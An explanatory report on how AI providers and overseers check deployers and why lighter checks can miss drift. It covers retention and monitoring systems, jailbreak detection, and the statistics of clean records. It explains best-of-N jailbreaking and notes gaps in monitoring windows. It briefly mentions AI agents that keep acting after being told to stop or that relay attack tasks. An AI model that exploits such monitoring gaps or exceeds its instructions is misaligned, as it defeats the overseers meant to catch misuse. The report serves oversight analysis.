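# Reducing oversight of trusted AI deployers over time and the risk of undetected drift from agreed standards

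## Deployers, overseers and the standards they agree on

A small number of firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make large language models and supply them to others. These firms are the providers, and the companies that build products on their models are the deployers. A deployer that uses the model unchanged in its own product is an integrator. One that trains the model further on its own data, which changes how the model behaves, is a fine-tuner. Both accept written rules of conduct, called the agreed standard, and an overseer checks whether they follow them. The overseer can be the provider, an outside auditor or a regulator.

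Checking costs money, exposes private conversations to strangers and can slow the product down. A deployer that has passed every check for a year will ask why it should keep accepting these burdens, and its overseer has other deployers to worry about. This is why there is interest in reduced inspection, which means checking a smaller share of a deployer's activity, or checking it less deeply, because of its track record (the history of its checked conduct). But reduced inspection may miss drift, which is a shift in the system's behaviour away from the agreed standard, whether or not anyone intends it.

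This section and later ones use an invented firm as an example. The firm fine-tunes a model to answer patients' questions, and the provider runs the resulting model on its own servers. The firm gives 10,000 answers a day and has agreed that at most 1 in 1,000 may breach the standard, where a breach is a single output or action that violates it. The firm can therefore meet its contract while patients receive up to 10 answers a day, or 3,650 a year, that breach the standard.

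### Who can see what

*Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, sorts the information about a deployed model into three kinds: who uses it, how they use it, and what harm results. Different parties hold each kind. For the patient-advice firm, the split is roughly as follows.

| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
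| Provider | Which account calls the model and how often; prompts and responses, for as long as it keeps them | What the firm's software does to an answer before the patient reads it; what the patient does next |
| Deployer | Its own training data and instructions to the model; whole conversations; complaints | How the provider trained the original model |
| Patient | One conversation | Whether the answer was typical, or whether a clinician looked at it |
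| Others affected, such as a child whose parent asked | The result | Possibly that AI played any part |
| Outside auditor or regulator | Whatever the others hand over | Everything else |

The provider can observe less than its row in the table suggests. The text that crosses its servers is the same whether a sentence advising a patient to halve a dose is a draft that a pharmacist will correct or a message that goes straight to the patient's phone. If the firm had instead downloaded an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can copy) and run it on its own machines, the provider would see no traffic.

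The parties also don't readily share the information they hold. Stein and Dunlop attribute model hosts' reluctance to competition and privacy concerns. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the same complaints, drawing on three workshops with practitioners and a review of 87 papers. It was published by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body for AI testing and standards. Activity logs may contain personal data that the holder cannot lawfully pass on without consent, and a provider's privacy promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. The workshop quotations are anonymous and come from note-takers, so they are evidence of what practitioners complain about, but not of how common each complaint is.

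For the same reason, testing a model before release is not enough. When the White House announced plans in 2026 to test the most capable models before release, the research organisation Data & Society objected in *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026) that a laboratory test covers a single point in a long chain. A fine-tuned medical assistant, for example, is created later in that chain.

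### What the deployer agrees to

Every customer accepts the provider's usage policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers anyone who submits inputs, including end users of other companies' products. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates the current version to 12 November 2026. The policy prohibits some uses outright and permits others, which it calls high-risk, on conditions. Medical advice is one of these high-risk uses. A qualified person with the authority to change the advice must meaningfully review any diagnosis or recommendation to start, stop or adjust a treatment before it reaches an individual who might rely on it. That individual must also be told that AI helped produce the advice. General information about how a condition or treatment works is exempt unless it is applied to the individual's circumstances.

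The patient-advice firm gets some questions that need a clinician and some that don't, and the same patient may ask both within a minute. For example, "What does this drug do?" doesn't need a clinician, but "My reading was high this morning, should I take two?" does. In what follows, the firm's standard is that its system gives general information without review and holds individual advice for a clinician to review. The typical breach is an individual recommendation sent without review.

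OpenAI's *Usage policies* (effective 20 November 2026) forbid tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". That wording leaves the deployer more room to decide what involvement is appropriate. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such clauses as also being a way for providers to shift legal responsibility onto users. A clause can do that in court even if no one monitors compliance with it.

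Neither policy sets a permitted rate of violations, so formally every violation counts. The provider decides how to respond, and Anthropic reserves the right to warn, throttle, limit, suspend or terminate. In practice, providers always let some deviation pass without a response, but customers cannot tell from the policies how much.

A negotiated addendum to the contract can be more specific, and the example's limit of 1 in 1,000 belongs there. OpenAI grants some partners written exceptions to some of its rules after reviewing the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's compliance commitments. Each exception applies only to that partner and that use, under those conditions. Anthropic may tailor use restrictions for certain government customers. The overseer of a deployer with such terms has to check it against its individual agreement, because the general policy no longer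 describes what the deployer agreed to.

The law also imposes some duties that the parties cannot contract out of. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues note in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) that the United States has no general requirement that deployers monitor their systems against the conditions of approval, and no standard mandatory channel for reporting failures. The European Union's AI Act does impose monitoring and serious-incident duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including some duties on deployers. The paper gives August 2026 as the starting date, but an amending law has since moved it to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (National Law Review, July 2026).

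The standards also change. An earlier *Usage Policy Update* from Anthropic applied the high-risk requirements only to consumer-facing outputs and exempted business-to-business interactions, whereas the current text applies them to anyone who uses the products to make such a recommendation. OpenAI's changelog lists fourteen revisions between February 2021 and October 2026. A deployer can therefore fall out of compliance without changing its code, and its track record under one version is only partial evidence of how it will behave under the next.

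### The instruments and what they cost

Providers once relied more on advance approval. Until October 2022, developers had to wait for OpenAI to approve an application. OpenAI then dropped the wait, and two weeks later it dropped registration too, saying it would instead look for violations by automated and manual means. From November 2026 it requires prior review of platforms that give third parties direct access to its models, but a firm that only builds a model into its product still needs no review. Oversight therefore depends mostly on what the overseer can learn after launch.

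The cheapest oversight tool per answer is a classifier, usually a smaller model that scores each prompt or response for the likelihood of a breach. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the system blocks the answer or sends it to a person. Suppose the patient-advice firm is exactly at its limit, with 10 breaches among 10,000 answers a day, and a classifier catches 90% of breaches while wrongly flagging 1% of acceptable answers. Each day it flags 9 breaches and about 100 harmless answers, and misses one breach. Because breaches are so rare, false alarms outnumber detected breaches by about eleven to one even with a fairly good classifier. The computing bill grows with traffic, and a machine processes every patient's question. Running the classifier before delivery makes every patient wait a little, but if it runs afterwards, the patient has already read the breach by the time it is caught.

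Mistakes at this stage affect customers. Anthropic states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports that Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025. The January 2026 and July 2026 editions of that page give 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. The page lists more grounds for enforcement from January 2026 on, which may explain part of the first increase but not the second. Most of these accounts are unlikely to belong to established deployers with contracts, so the counts show the scale of automated enforcement but reveal little about how well it works on trusted business customers.

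If a new kind of bad answer comes to light in June, an overseer with stored prompts and responses can search for it in May's traffic. The main drawback is privacy, since storing thirty days of the firm's traffic puts 300,000 answers to patients on another company's computers. Anthropic's published retention periods show one compromise. For consumers who do not let it train on their chats, *How long do you store my data* gives up to 30 days for ordinary storage, up to two years for flagged conversations and up to seven years for the classifier's scores. *Data input controls and audit*, an older Anthropic page, applies the seven-year period for scores to all products. After two years, then, a score can remain when the conversation has been deleted, and nobody can check whether the classifier was right. Some business customers arrange for the provider to keep no copy at all (zero data retention),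 which leaves the overseer with no stored traffic to search.

Human review of flagged material supplies the judgement that a classifier lacks, but it is also the main expense. At an assumed three minutes an answer, reading all 10,000 would take 500 hours a day, the work of more than sixty full-time reviewers, who would need clinical training for medical answers. Reading only the 109 or so that the classifier flags takes about five and a half hours. That saving explains why overseers rely on flags, but reviewers who see only flagged answers never learn what the classifier misses. To find out, they have to read some unflagged answers picked at random, nearly all of which will be fine. A random 100 answers a day from the firm at its limit would contain one breach every ten days on average. A trusted deployer would want this tedious reading cut first, but it is the only part of the routine that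 does not depend on the classifier being right.

An audit examines the organisation behind the traffic, including who may change the model, what testing precedes a change, and whether the clinicians really review what they sign. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose such audits for the companies that develop the most capable models, and much of their reasoning also applies to deployers. They define four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice, and the upper two are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at the fourth level, so an audit today depends partly on what the company chooses to disclose. Audits also take staff time and require access to trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as models, software and users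 change. They recommend combining occasional deep audits with reviews triggered by major changes and continuous automated checks on whatever changes fastest. This is sensible, but it means an audit cannot simply replace the other instruments.

Incident reports from patients, clinicians or the deployer's own staff require the least from the overseer but arrive last, usually after the harm has occurred. They can reveal problems that no classifier was built to detect. However, they depend on someone noticing a problem, and a patient who follows wrong advice but recovers anyway sees nothing to report. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops said people lacked incentives to report incidents, and expected only unhappy users to answer pop-up surveys. When reports about a trusted deployer fall or stop, it is therefore hard to tell whether there are fewer breaches or people are just reporting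 less.

### Why the checking is patchy already

Rao and colleagues collected complaints about cost but no prices, so nobody can work out from their report how much a given level of inspection would save. They do show that full inspection, the supposed starting point from which a deployer earns reduced oversight, often does not exist. Participants said that many organisations do not monitor for violations of terms of service at all, including violations by those who fine-tune a model. Logs are spread across the separate components of a system, so reconstructing one answer may require combining records from several places. Labelled examples of correct output, against which to judge new output, are scarce. Customers see little reason to pay for monitoring as an extra feature. One participant asked how anyone can trust a company's internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures are so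 common, and the report does not answer the question.

It also leaves open who should monitor, how often, and what should trigger a fresh evaluation. Participants wanted "deviation thresholds", set in advance, that would prompt a review or a correction, but the report does not propose any. An overseer who wants to check the patient-advice firm less closely therefore has little settled practice to follow. The overseer must decide when a good record justifies reading fewer of the 10,000 daily answers, and how far the firm's conduct may move from the agreed standard before someone must act. The overseer also needs a way to find any part of the firm's system that departs from that standard while fewer people are looking.

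## What AI providers now relax for trusted customers

Providers already relax some checks for customers they trust. They can let the model and the classifiers around it refuse fewer requests, stop storing prompts and responses, or stop having employees read the ones they store. Fewer refusals would spare the patient-advice firm some of the classifier's false alarms, and either of the other two changes would keep its patients' conversations more private.

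The difference between blocking and recording matters to an overseer because a provider that blocks less can still find a breach later if it has kept records. When Anthropic gives security firms fewer refusals, it generally still records their use. Anthropic and its business customers disputed recording from June to November 2026.

### Fewer refusals for security work

Blocking is a particular nuisance in cybersecurity because defenders and attackers often ask a model for the same thing. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), revised in October, reduces blocking for qualifying security professionals on Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anyone can use Anthropic's generally available models to look for vulnerabilities in their own source code or to sort security alerts, but the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or attempts to confirm that an exploit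 works. People who do that work professionally can apply to the programme.

Anthropic used to offer one level of access and now offers three, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized. (A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weak points.) An organisation applies once, and Anthropic places it in the highest tier its application supports, aiming to reply within seven business days. Individuals can get only Defense Access. Anthropic and the US government together review every organisation in depth for Specialized Access, so a government has a say in which private companies are trusted at the top tier. The two are working to make more organisations eligible, inside and outside the United States. Members of Project Glasswing, an earlier programme in which selected companies tested Anthropic's most advanced models against their own systems, move into this tier without new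 approval for the models they already use.

Each tier has its own security requirements. Members with Defense Access have until 15 December 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant multi-factor login and stop using API keys, the secret codes that identify a customer's software to the provider. Until then, their keys expire every seven days. These precautions are sensible because an account that gets fewer refusals is worth stealing. They help establish that the person using the account belongs to the approved organisation, but they provide little information about what that person does with it.

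For deployers, the most important limit is that approval covers only security work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. A firm that wants to use its access for clients must apply again for each service. Anthropic accepts such applications for managed services, in which the firm's own staff operate the model and the client receives only a finished result, such as a report or patched code. The applicant confirms six security commitments and names a company officer who signs off. A firm whose clients would themselves use something built on the model, such as a scanner, can register its interest but cannot yet apply. Most integrators therefore cannot pass reduced blocking on to their users, however well they have behaved.

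The programme requires data retention and, by default, that people can review what the automated systems flag. The usage policy still applies in full. Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw any grant, though this power would be much less effective without the retained data.

OpenAI's counterpart is Daybreak, which has Blue and Red tiers. The public version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, refuses advanced cyber requests. When OpenAI launched the model in September 2026, it said it would use Daybreak to expand access and roll out less restrictive cyber safeguards. These changes, too, relax the blocking of requests.

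### The dispute over stored prompts

Before June 2026, Anthropic offered businesses zero data retention on the models they used through the API (the interface by which one company's software calls another's). Even under this arrangement, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep whatever data the law requires, and may keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged session for up to two years.

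On 9 June Anthropic withdrew the zero-retention arrangement for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires every prompt and output to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. The rule covers the Mythos models and the Fable models, which are the same underlying models with additional safeguards, particularly for cyber and biological risks. Other models stayed under the old terms. A company could switch on retention in a single workspace (a separate compartment of its account) and keep zero retention in the rest.

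Anthropic argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One of its examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation independently has a 1 in 200 chance of getting past the safeguards, an attacker who sends 500 has about a 92% chance of at least one success. When a provider checks each request without keeping a record, the refusals look unrelated and the successful attempt looks like an acceptable answer. With a month of records, the provider can see that one account sent 500 nearly identical prompts. Anthropic also mentioned espionage and data extortion, where a single step may look like routine work.

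By default, the company's employees cannot open retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. The system deletes unflagged text after 30 days unless the law requires otherwise.

Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. The company also saw a risk to its business, especially if competitors did not do the same.

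The fullest account of customers' objections to Anthropic's rule is Anthropic's own *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It reports that regulated firms generally accept the security argument but have trouble working under the rule. If another company stores their data, they have to notify their own customers and update contracts. Many also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Their own staff are trained and cleared to read such material, but Anthropic's reviewers are not. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* concludes that the customers objected only to who does the review. That may be true of the more than 100 firms Anthropic consulted, which included every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important.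 But Help Net Security describes them as a self-selected group of large buyers, and a smaller deployer without a security department might have quite different objections.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across requests without showing the text to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI said the system would let it keep offering zero retention, and that some other recent deployments had required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content.

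OpenAI nevertheless diagnosed almost the same problem as Anthropic. Both described bad actors who probe safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as research, and OpenAI added the case of an AI agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example from OpenAI in which each request looks like ordinary research and only the whole set suggests an attempted cyberattack. The companies differed over how much raw text a provider needs to hold. Interviewed in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the provider to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. He added that no system can detect behaviour over time without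 retaining some information.

The shared diagnosis is plausible, and at least one documented case supports it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Neither company's announcement includes an estimate of how much misuse request-by-request checks miss, or how much of it a month of stored text would reveal. Help Net Security points out that Anthropic called for storage over a meaningful period without arguing for 30 days specifically. An attacker who took one step every five weeks would never have two steps inside the same 30-day window.

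On 1 September, thirteen days after OpenAI's preview, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which moves the stored text into the customer's own cloud account. According to Metz, Bloomberg had already reported in August that Anthropic was developing such a system, so the announcement may not be the concession to a competitor that it looks like.

The new system was not ready, so Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the meantime. The public beta opened on 23 November, which meant that for nearly twelve weeks some customers could use Fable with only the one-request-at-a-time screening that Anthropic had called inadequate in June. Anthropic said it did this to make the transition smooth. It did not argue that these customers posed a lower risk, and part of its own case for monitoring suggests that their good character would not have been enough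 to justify the exemption. Some of the misuse it had seen involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers. Anyone using a stolen key gets the customer's privileges, and an agent can exceed its instructions even at a reputable firm.

Organisations that Anthropic had exempted from retention on Fable or Mythos could also use the Cyber Verification Program with zero retention. They could therefore have fewer refusals and no stored record at the same time. Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models, did not yet support the human review of flags that the programme requires by default, so Anthropic opened the programme there only to organisations with a retention exemption.

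### Where the text and the alerts go

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the model answers a customer's request subject to the usual real-time checks, and the system then writes an encrypted record to storage that the customer owns. The record can include the prompt, the response and the model's reasoning, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's documentation. The customer must keep the record for 30 days, as under the June rule. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that Anthropic software run by the cloud service makes occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data.

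If a scan finds a suspicious pattern, the software creates an alert file that Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The file contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. It contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team investigates and reports back to Anthropic.

Private Safety Processing has a similar overall structure, though OpenAI has published less about the intermediate steps. The table compares both systems with the June rule.

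| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | With Anthropic, or with the cloud company that hosts the model | On infrastructure the customer controls; OpenAI is developing an option to use its own servers | In the customer's own cloud account |
| Who holds the encryption keys | Eligible customers may add their own | The customer, including for text on OpenAI's servers | The customer |
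| What the provider learns from a flag | The flagged text, through a few approved reviewers | The category and severity of the alert | That an alert exists, with some metadata |
| Who investigates | The provider | The customer, who may choose to share text with OpenAI | The customer |

OpenAI uses its limited signal to decide whether to take enforcement action. A customer that disagrees can investigate its own systems and send OpenAI the relevant conversations as part of an appeal. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that the company has said little about how it will handle false positives. This matters because staff who see only a category and a severity cannot read the text to tell a false alarm from a real attack. As a legal exception, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, whatever the customer's retention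 terms.

The accounts of Anthropic's system do not fully agree. Abdullahi says the customer's team reviews flagged transcripts, but Exame reports that the stored records are in a protected format that the customer's staff cannot read directly. Both could be right if the team uses the identification numbers to look up conversations in its own separate logs. A customer without such logs might then receive an alert that no one at either company could easily check. The accounts also leave unclear whether Anthropic keeps flagged text. Under a heading that covers every arrangement, Anthropic states its right to keep flagged sessions for up to two years, but Help Net Security reports the company's assurance that it keeps no copy once the data has moved to the customer's storage.

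Gogia thought the architecture of OpenAI's design was feasible and verification was the hard part. The difficulty is greater for overseeing deployers than for security in general. If an outsider steals a bank's key, it makes sense to alert the bank, because the bank wants to catch the thief. But if the deployer's own product is the problem, the same design sends the alert to the party with the most to lose from confirming it. Anthropic at least knows that an alert exists, but its announcement does not explain what happens if a customer ignores one, deletes the records or withdraws the key.

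These systems also don't check for most of what agreed standards cover. Anthropic says they look for signs of stolen credentials and for serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities. The patient-advice firm could send ten dose recommendations a day without a clinician's review and show none of these signs. If someone then raised a concern, the provider would have to ask the firm for the text before searching it.

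A health company in the United States may not need zero retention. Anthropic offers a separate arrangement for customers subject to HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, and recommends it for protected health information. This arrangement allows storage but protects the data with encryption, access controls and audit logs. So the sensitivity of medical conversations does not by itself prevent the provider from keeping a record of them.

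Both new systems are at an early stage. Anthropic's beta is open to eligible customers through its own platform and those of Amazon and Google, with support for Microsoft's platform due later. It covers requests through the Messages API, the standard interface to the models. Some other services stop working under it, including large batch jobs and the agents that Anthropic hosts. The arrangement doesn't cover files that customers upload, which Anthropic keeps under its standard policy.

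OpenAI had promised to start its rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. The rollout began that month, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a report by the Russian site ixbt.com, but by late November it had reached only a small group of companies, and OpenAI had set no date for the rest. OpenAI does not appear to have published the white paper.

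On 25 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a closed trial of a more restrictive system called Private Inference. It uses confidential computing, which runs the model inside isolated hardware so that prompts and responses stay hidden from OpenAI even during processing. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, argues in the abstract of his conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that they can support strong safety checks without routine human access and give better guarantees than a written policy. He also lists remaining difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates, which are all situations where a person would normally want to look inside the system.

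### How a customer comes to count as trusted

The admission criteria that Anthropic publishes for these arrangements do not include a period of clean conduct. The Cyber Verification Program has the most detailed list. Anthropic considers the nature of the organisation's work, whether it can confirm the organisation's identity, the security controls, the legal environment, and the risk that someone could divert the access or compel the organisation to hand it over. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Under the application instructions, applicants supply their identity, a description of their security work and an attestation to the controls, but do not have to supply a history of past use.

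The providers publish less about who qualifies for the retention arrangements. The request form in Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* is for confirming eligibility and does not guarantee access, but it gives no criteria that customers could check themselves against. OpenAI's announcement likewise refers to eligible API customers without saying what makes them eligible.

Conduct may still affect access even though Anthropic doesn't name it as a factor. Anthropic says that access depends on factors "including" the ones it names, so a reviewer could presumably look at an applicant's past violations. Existing members of the cyber programme keep their access and move to the new tiers without reapplying, but this is based on their earlier admission, not on how they have used the models since. Conduct could matter most clearly in decisions to withdraw a grant of access, although the programme's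 terms don't list the grounds for doing so.

The published factors suit the cyber programme's aim of keeping a powerful tool out of the wrong hands. Identity checks and secure logins reduce that risk from the first day, before a deployer has any record. They are much weaker evidence that a deployer's product will keep meeting a standard of conduct over the following months. The patient-advice firm could prove its identity, describe a legitimate purpose and protect every account, and still exceed its agreed limit on breaches.

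Customers in these programmes get the relaxed terms of their tier on admission, rather than in steps. Anthropic has published no schedule for reducing checks after six good months and restoring them after a bad one. An overseer who wants to reward the firm's good conduct with fewer inspections would have to decide how many checked answers are enough, based on what can be statistically inferred from a clean record.

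## What a clean record shows

The case for checking a deployer less because of its good record has four premises:

- Reviewers found no breaches in the answers they checked.
- They would have found a breach if there had been one.
- The system that gave those answers is the one still in use.
- The deployer behaves the same way when nobody is checking.

If all four are true, the record is good evidence about the answers nobody will read. The usual statistics for a clean record account only for the number of answers the reviewers checked and assume the other conditions hold.

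### What a run of clean answers can prove

Suppose an overseer picks n of the patient-advice firm's answers at random and finds no breach. If the firm's true breach rate is r, each answer is clean with probability 1 − r, and all n are clean with probability (1 − r)^n. The overseer wants to know how high r could be before such a run becomes implausible, which by convention means a chance of 5%. Setting (1 − r)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives an upper bound:

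r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. The shortcut is familiar in medicine. Surgeons were claiming series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications when Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, that a clean series of n patients (for n above 30) is compatible with a true risk as high as 3/n.

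For 3,000 clean answers, the bound is 0.0998%, just under the firm's limit of 1 in 1,000 (0.1%). At 100 random checks a day, the firm could build that record in a month.

A firm with a breach rate of exactly 0.1% would get through 3,000 checks without a breach about one time in twenty. This does not mean that a firm with a clean record has a 95% chance of complying. If the firm could repeat the checks every month and needed only one clean month, its chance of succeeding within a year would be about 46%. The overseer therefore has to decide in advance which answers will count.

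Good firms can also fail the test. A firm that breaches the standard in 1 answer in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of 3,000 clean checks. The overseer could allow one breach and still support the same bound, but would then need to check about 4,750 answers, and the firm's chance of passing would rise only to 31%. So a record that contains a breach is weak evidence that a firm is over its limit.

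The formula also assumes that whether one answer is clean doesn't affect the chance that the next one is. Suppose the software that holds answers for clinicians fails on one day in ten, and 1% of the answers on those days are breaches. The average breach rate is still 0.1%. If the overseer reads 3,000 answers from a single day, there is a 90% chance of finding no breaches. Reading 100 a day for 30 days lowers that chance to about 14%, which is still above the 5% the formula gives. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* warns that in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlations between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Spreading the checks over time and across types of question reduces this problem with little extra work.

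### Breaches that reviewers miss

If reviewers recognise only a share c of the breaches they read, they see breaches at c times the true rate r. After n clean answers, the upper bound on r is then about 3/(c × n). If reviewers catch 60% of breaches, the firm needs 5,000 clean answers to support a claim that would need 3,000 with perfect reviewers. If they catch 20%, it needs 15,000.

Catch rates that low do occur. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) compares human annotators with a committee of three recent AI models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. In 30 sampled runs from ClawsBench, a benchmark for AI agents, the humans identified five policy violations and the committee found one of them. Five violations are far too few to estimate a catch rate precisely. The committee agreed with the humans on 24 of the 30 runs, but a reviewer who marked every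 run as clean would have agreed with them on 25. When breaches are rare, overall agreement is almost useless for measuring whether a reviewer can find them.

AI judges can also raise too many false alarms. In *PROBE* (2026), a study of auditing whether AI agents comply with policies, a judge model flagged 77% of 207 cases as violations, while humans flagged 20%. It missed only 4 violations but raised 121 false alarms. A deployer checked by that judge would never have a clean record unless a reviewer overruled its flags, and a tired reviewer who dismisses three in four will probably dismiss some real breaches too. The catch rate in the formula should therefore be that of the whole procedure, including the reviewer.

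The rate also depends on the kind of breach. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which studies AI agents that keep a memory of earlier tasks, reports that its judge caught 98% of confidentiality violations but 86% of authorization violations. The patient-advice firm's typical breach, a recommendation sent without a clinician's approval, is more like an authorization violation, so an average over all breaches could overstate how often the reviewers catch it.

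Human reviewers also make mistakes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) compares platform content reviewers' decisions with labels settled by experts. It scores them out of 100, combining the share of violations caught with the share of flags that were correct. A majority vote of three trained reviewers took three times the labour of a single reviewer but scored only about three points higher.

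An overseer can measure its catch rate by planting known breaches among the sampled answers. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted breaches, the true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%, so a cautious overseer would use 50% and ask for 6,000 clean answers. But the planted breaches have to resemble real ones, and nobody knows what the undiscovered ones look like.

Reading more answers doesn't help if what reviewers read contains no evidence of a breach. The provider can't tell from an answer's text whether a clinician approved it, so its reviewers may catch almost none of the firm's typical breaches. In that case, no number of clean answers would support the claim. The overseer would have to check each sampled answer against the firm's log of clinical reviews and have some reason to trust the log.

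In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the software reliability specialists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini observed a similar shift in their field. Cheaper computing had made very long tests feasible, so the limit on confidence increasingly came from doubts about whether the mechanism judging each test result was correct. AI judges have likewise made it cheap to read every answer.

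### A system that does not stay the same

A clean record is evidence only about the system that produced it, so the firm's system has to stay unchanged while the checks accumulate. For a limit of 0.1%, that takes only a month or two. Rarer and more serious breaches require far longer. For example, showing that the system recommends a lethal dose less than once in 10 million answers requires about 30 million clean answers, which would take more than eight years even if reviewers read everything the firm produces.

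In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered aircraft and other safety-critical systems, some of which had to fail less than once in a billion hours. They asked what an observer who starts with no opinion about a program should expect after it has run for a time t₀ without failure. Under their model, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t), so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

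If we count answers instead of hours, the patient-advice firm's 3,000 clean answers imply a 50% chance that the next 3,000 will all be clean and a 23% chance that the next full day's 10,000 will be. A clean record can therefore be evidence of a low breach rate even when some breaches are still likely.

An observer who starts with a favourable opinion can reach stronger conclusions, but those conclusions then depend mostly on that opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who wants to conclude from only a thousand hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours must essentially believe it beforehand. Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the frequent faults appear early and the rare ones remain. In one command and control system, increasing testing nearly twelvefold lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold.

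Deployed AI systems rarely stay the same for long, since the provider may replace the model and the firm may retrain it or rewrite its instructions. Any of these changes can alter answers that nobody meant to change. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that the harm this could cause has no upper limit. They also worked out how far to trust a new product when its development method has always succeeded before. If all n earlier products met their reliability requirements, an observer with no prior opinion should expect the next to do so with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). They thought the assumptions behind this formula were, if anything, optimistic. Applied to model updates, the formula would give a firm with eight trouble-free updates a one in ten chance of trouble with the ninth.

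Throwing away the whole record after an update seems wasteful if the update was small. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates partial credit for the earlier record of a self-driving car. In its example, a car has driven without failure in winter and now has to be assessed for summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and the method uses the most pessimistic starting beliefs compatible with that judgement and a few others. A thousand clean winter scenarios then replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less credit, until the total levels off.

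That exchange rate of roughly eight to one applies to a change in conditions with the same software. The paper leaves software updates to future work, and a retrained language model could well deserve less credit. Still, the calculation shows why a clean record keeps some of its value after an update, and why the remaining value may be small even when the assessor is fairly sure that nothing got worse.

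Some industries expect a long operating history. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, cite a European railway standard that recommends, for the most critical systems, a million hours of operation, at least two years' experience and documentation of even minor changes. They note that the standard gives no explanation for these figures. A hosted language model might go through several versions in two years.

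A more promising way to save effort is to run the old and new versions on the same cases. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes this approach for AI systems that analyse scientific studies. The new version's error rate equals the old version's rate, plus the rate of errors only the new version makes, minus the rate of errors only the old version makes. An assessor who already has a bound on the old rate needs new evidence only about the errors the new version adds.

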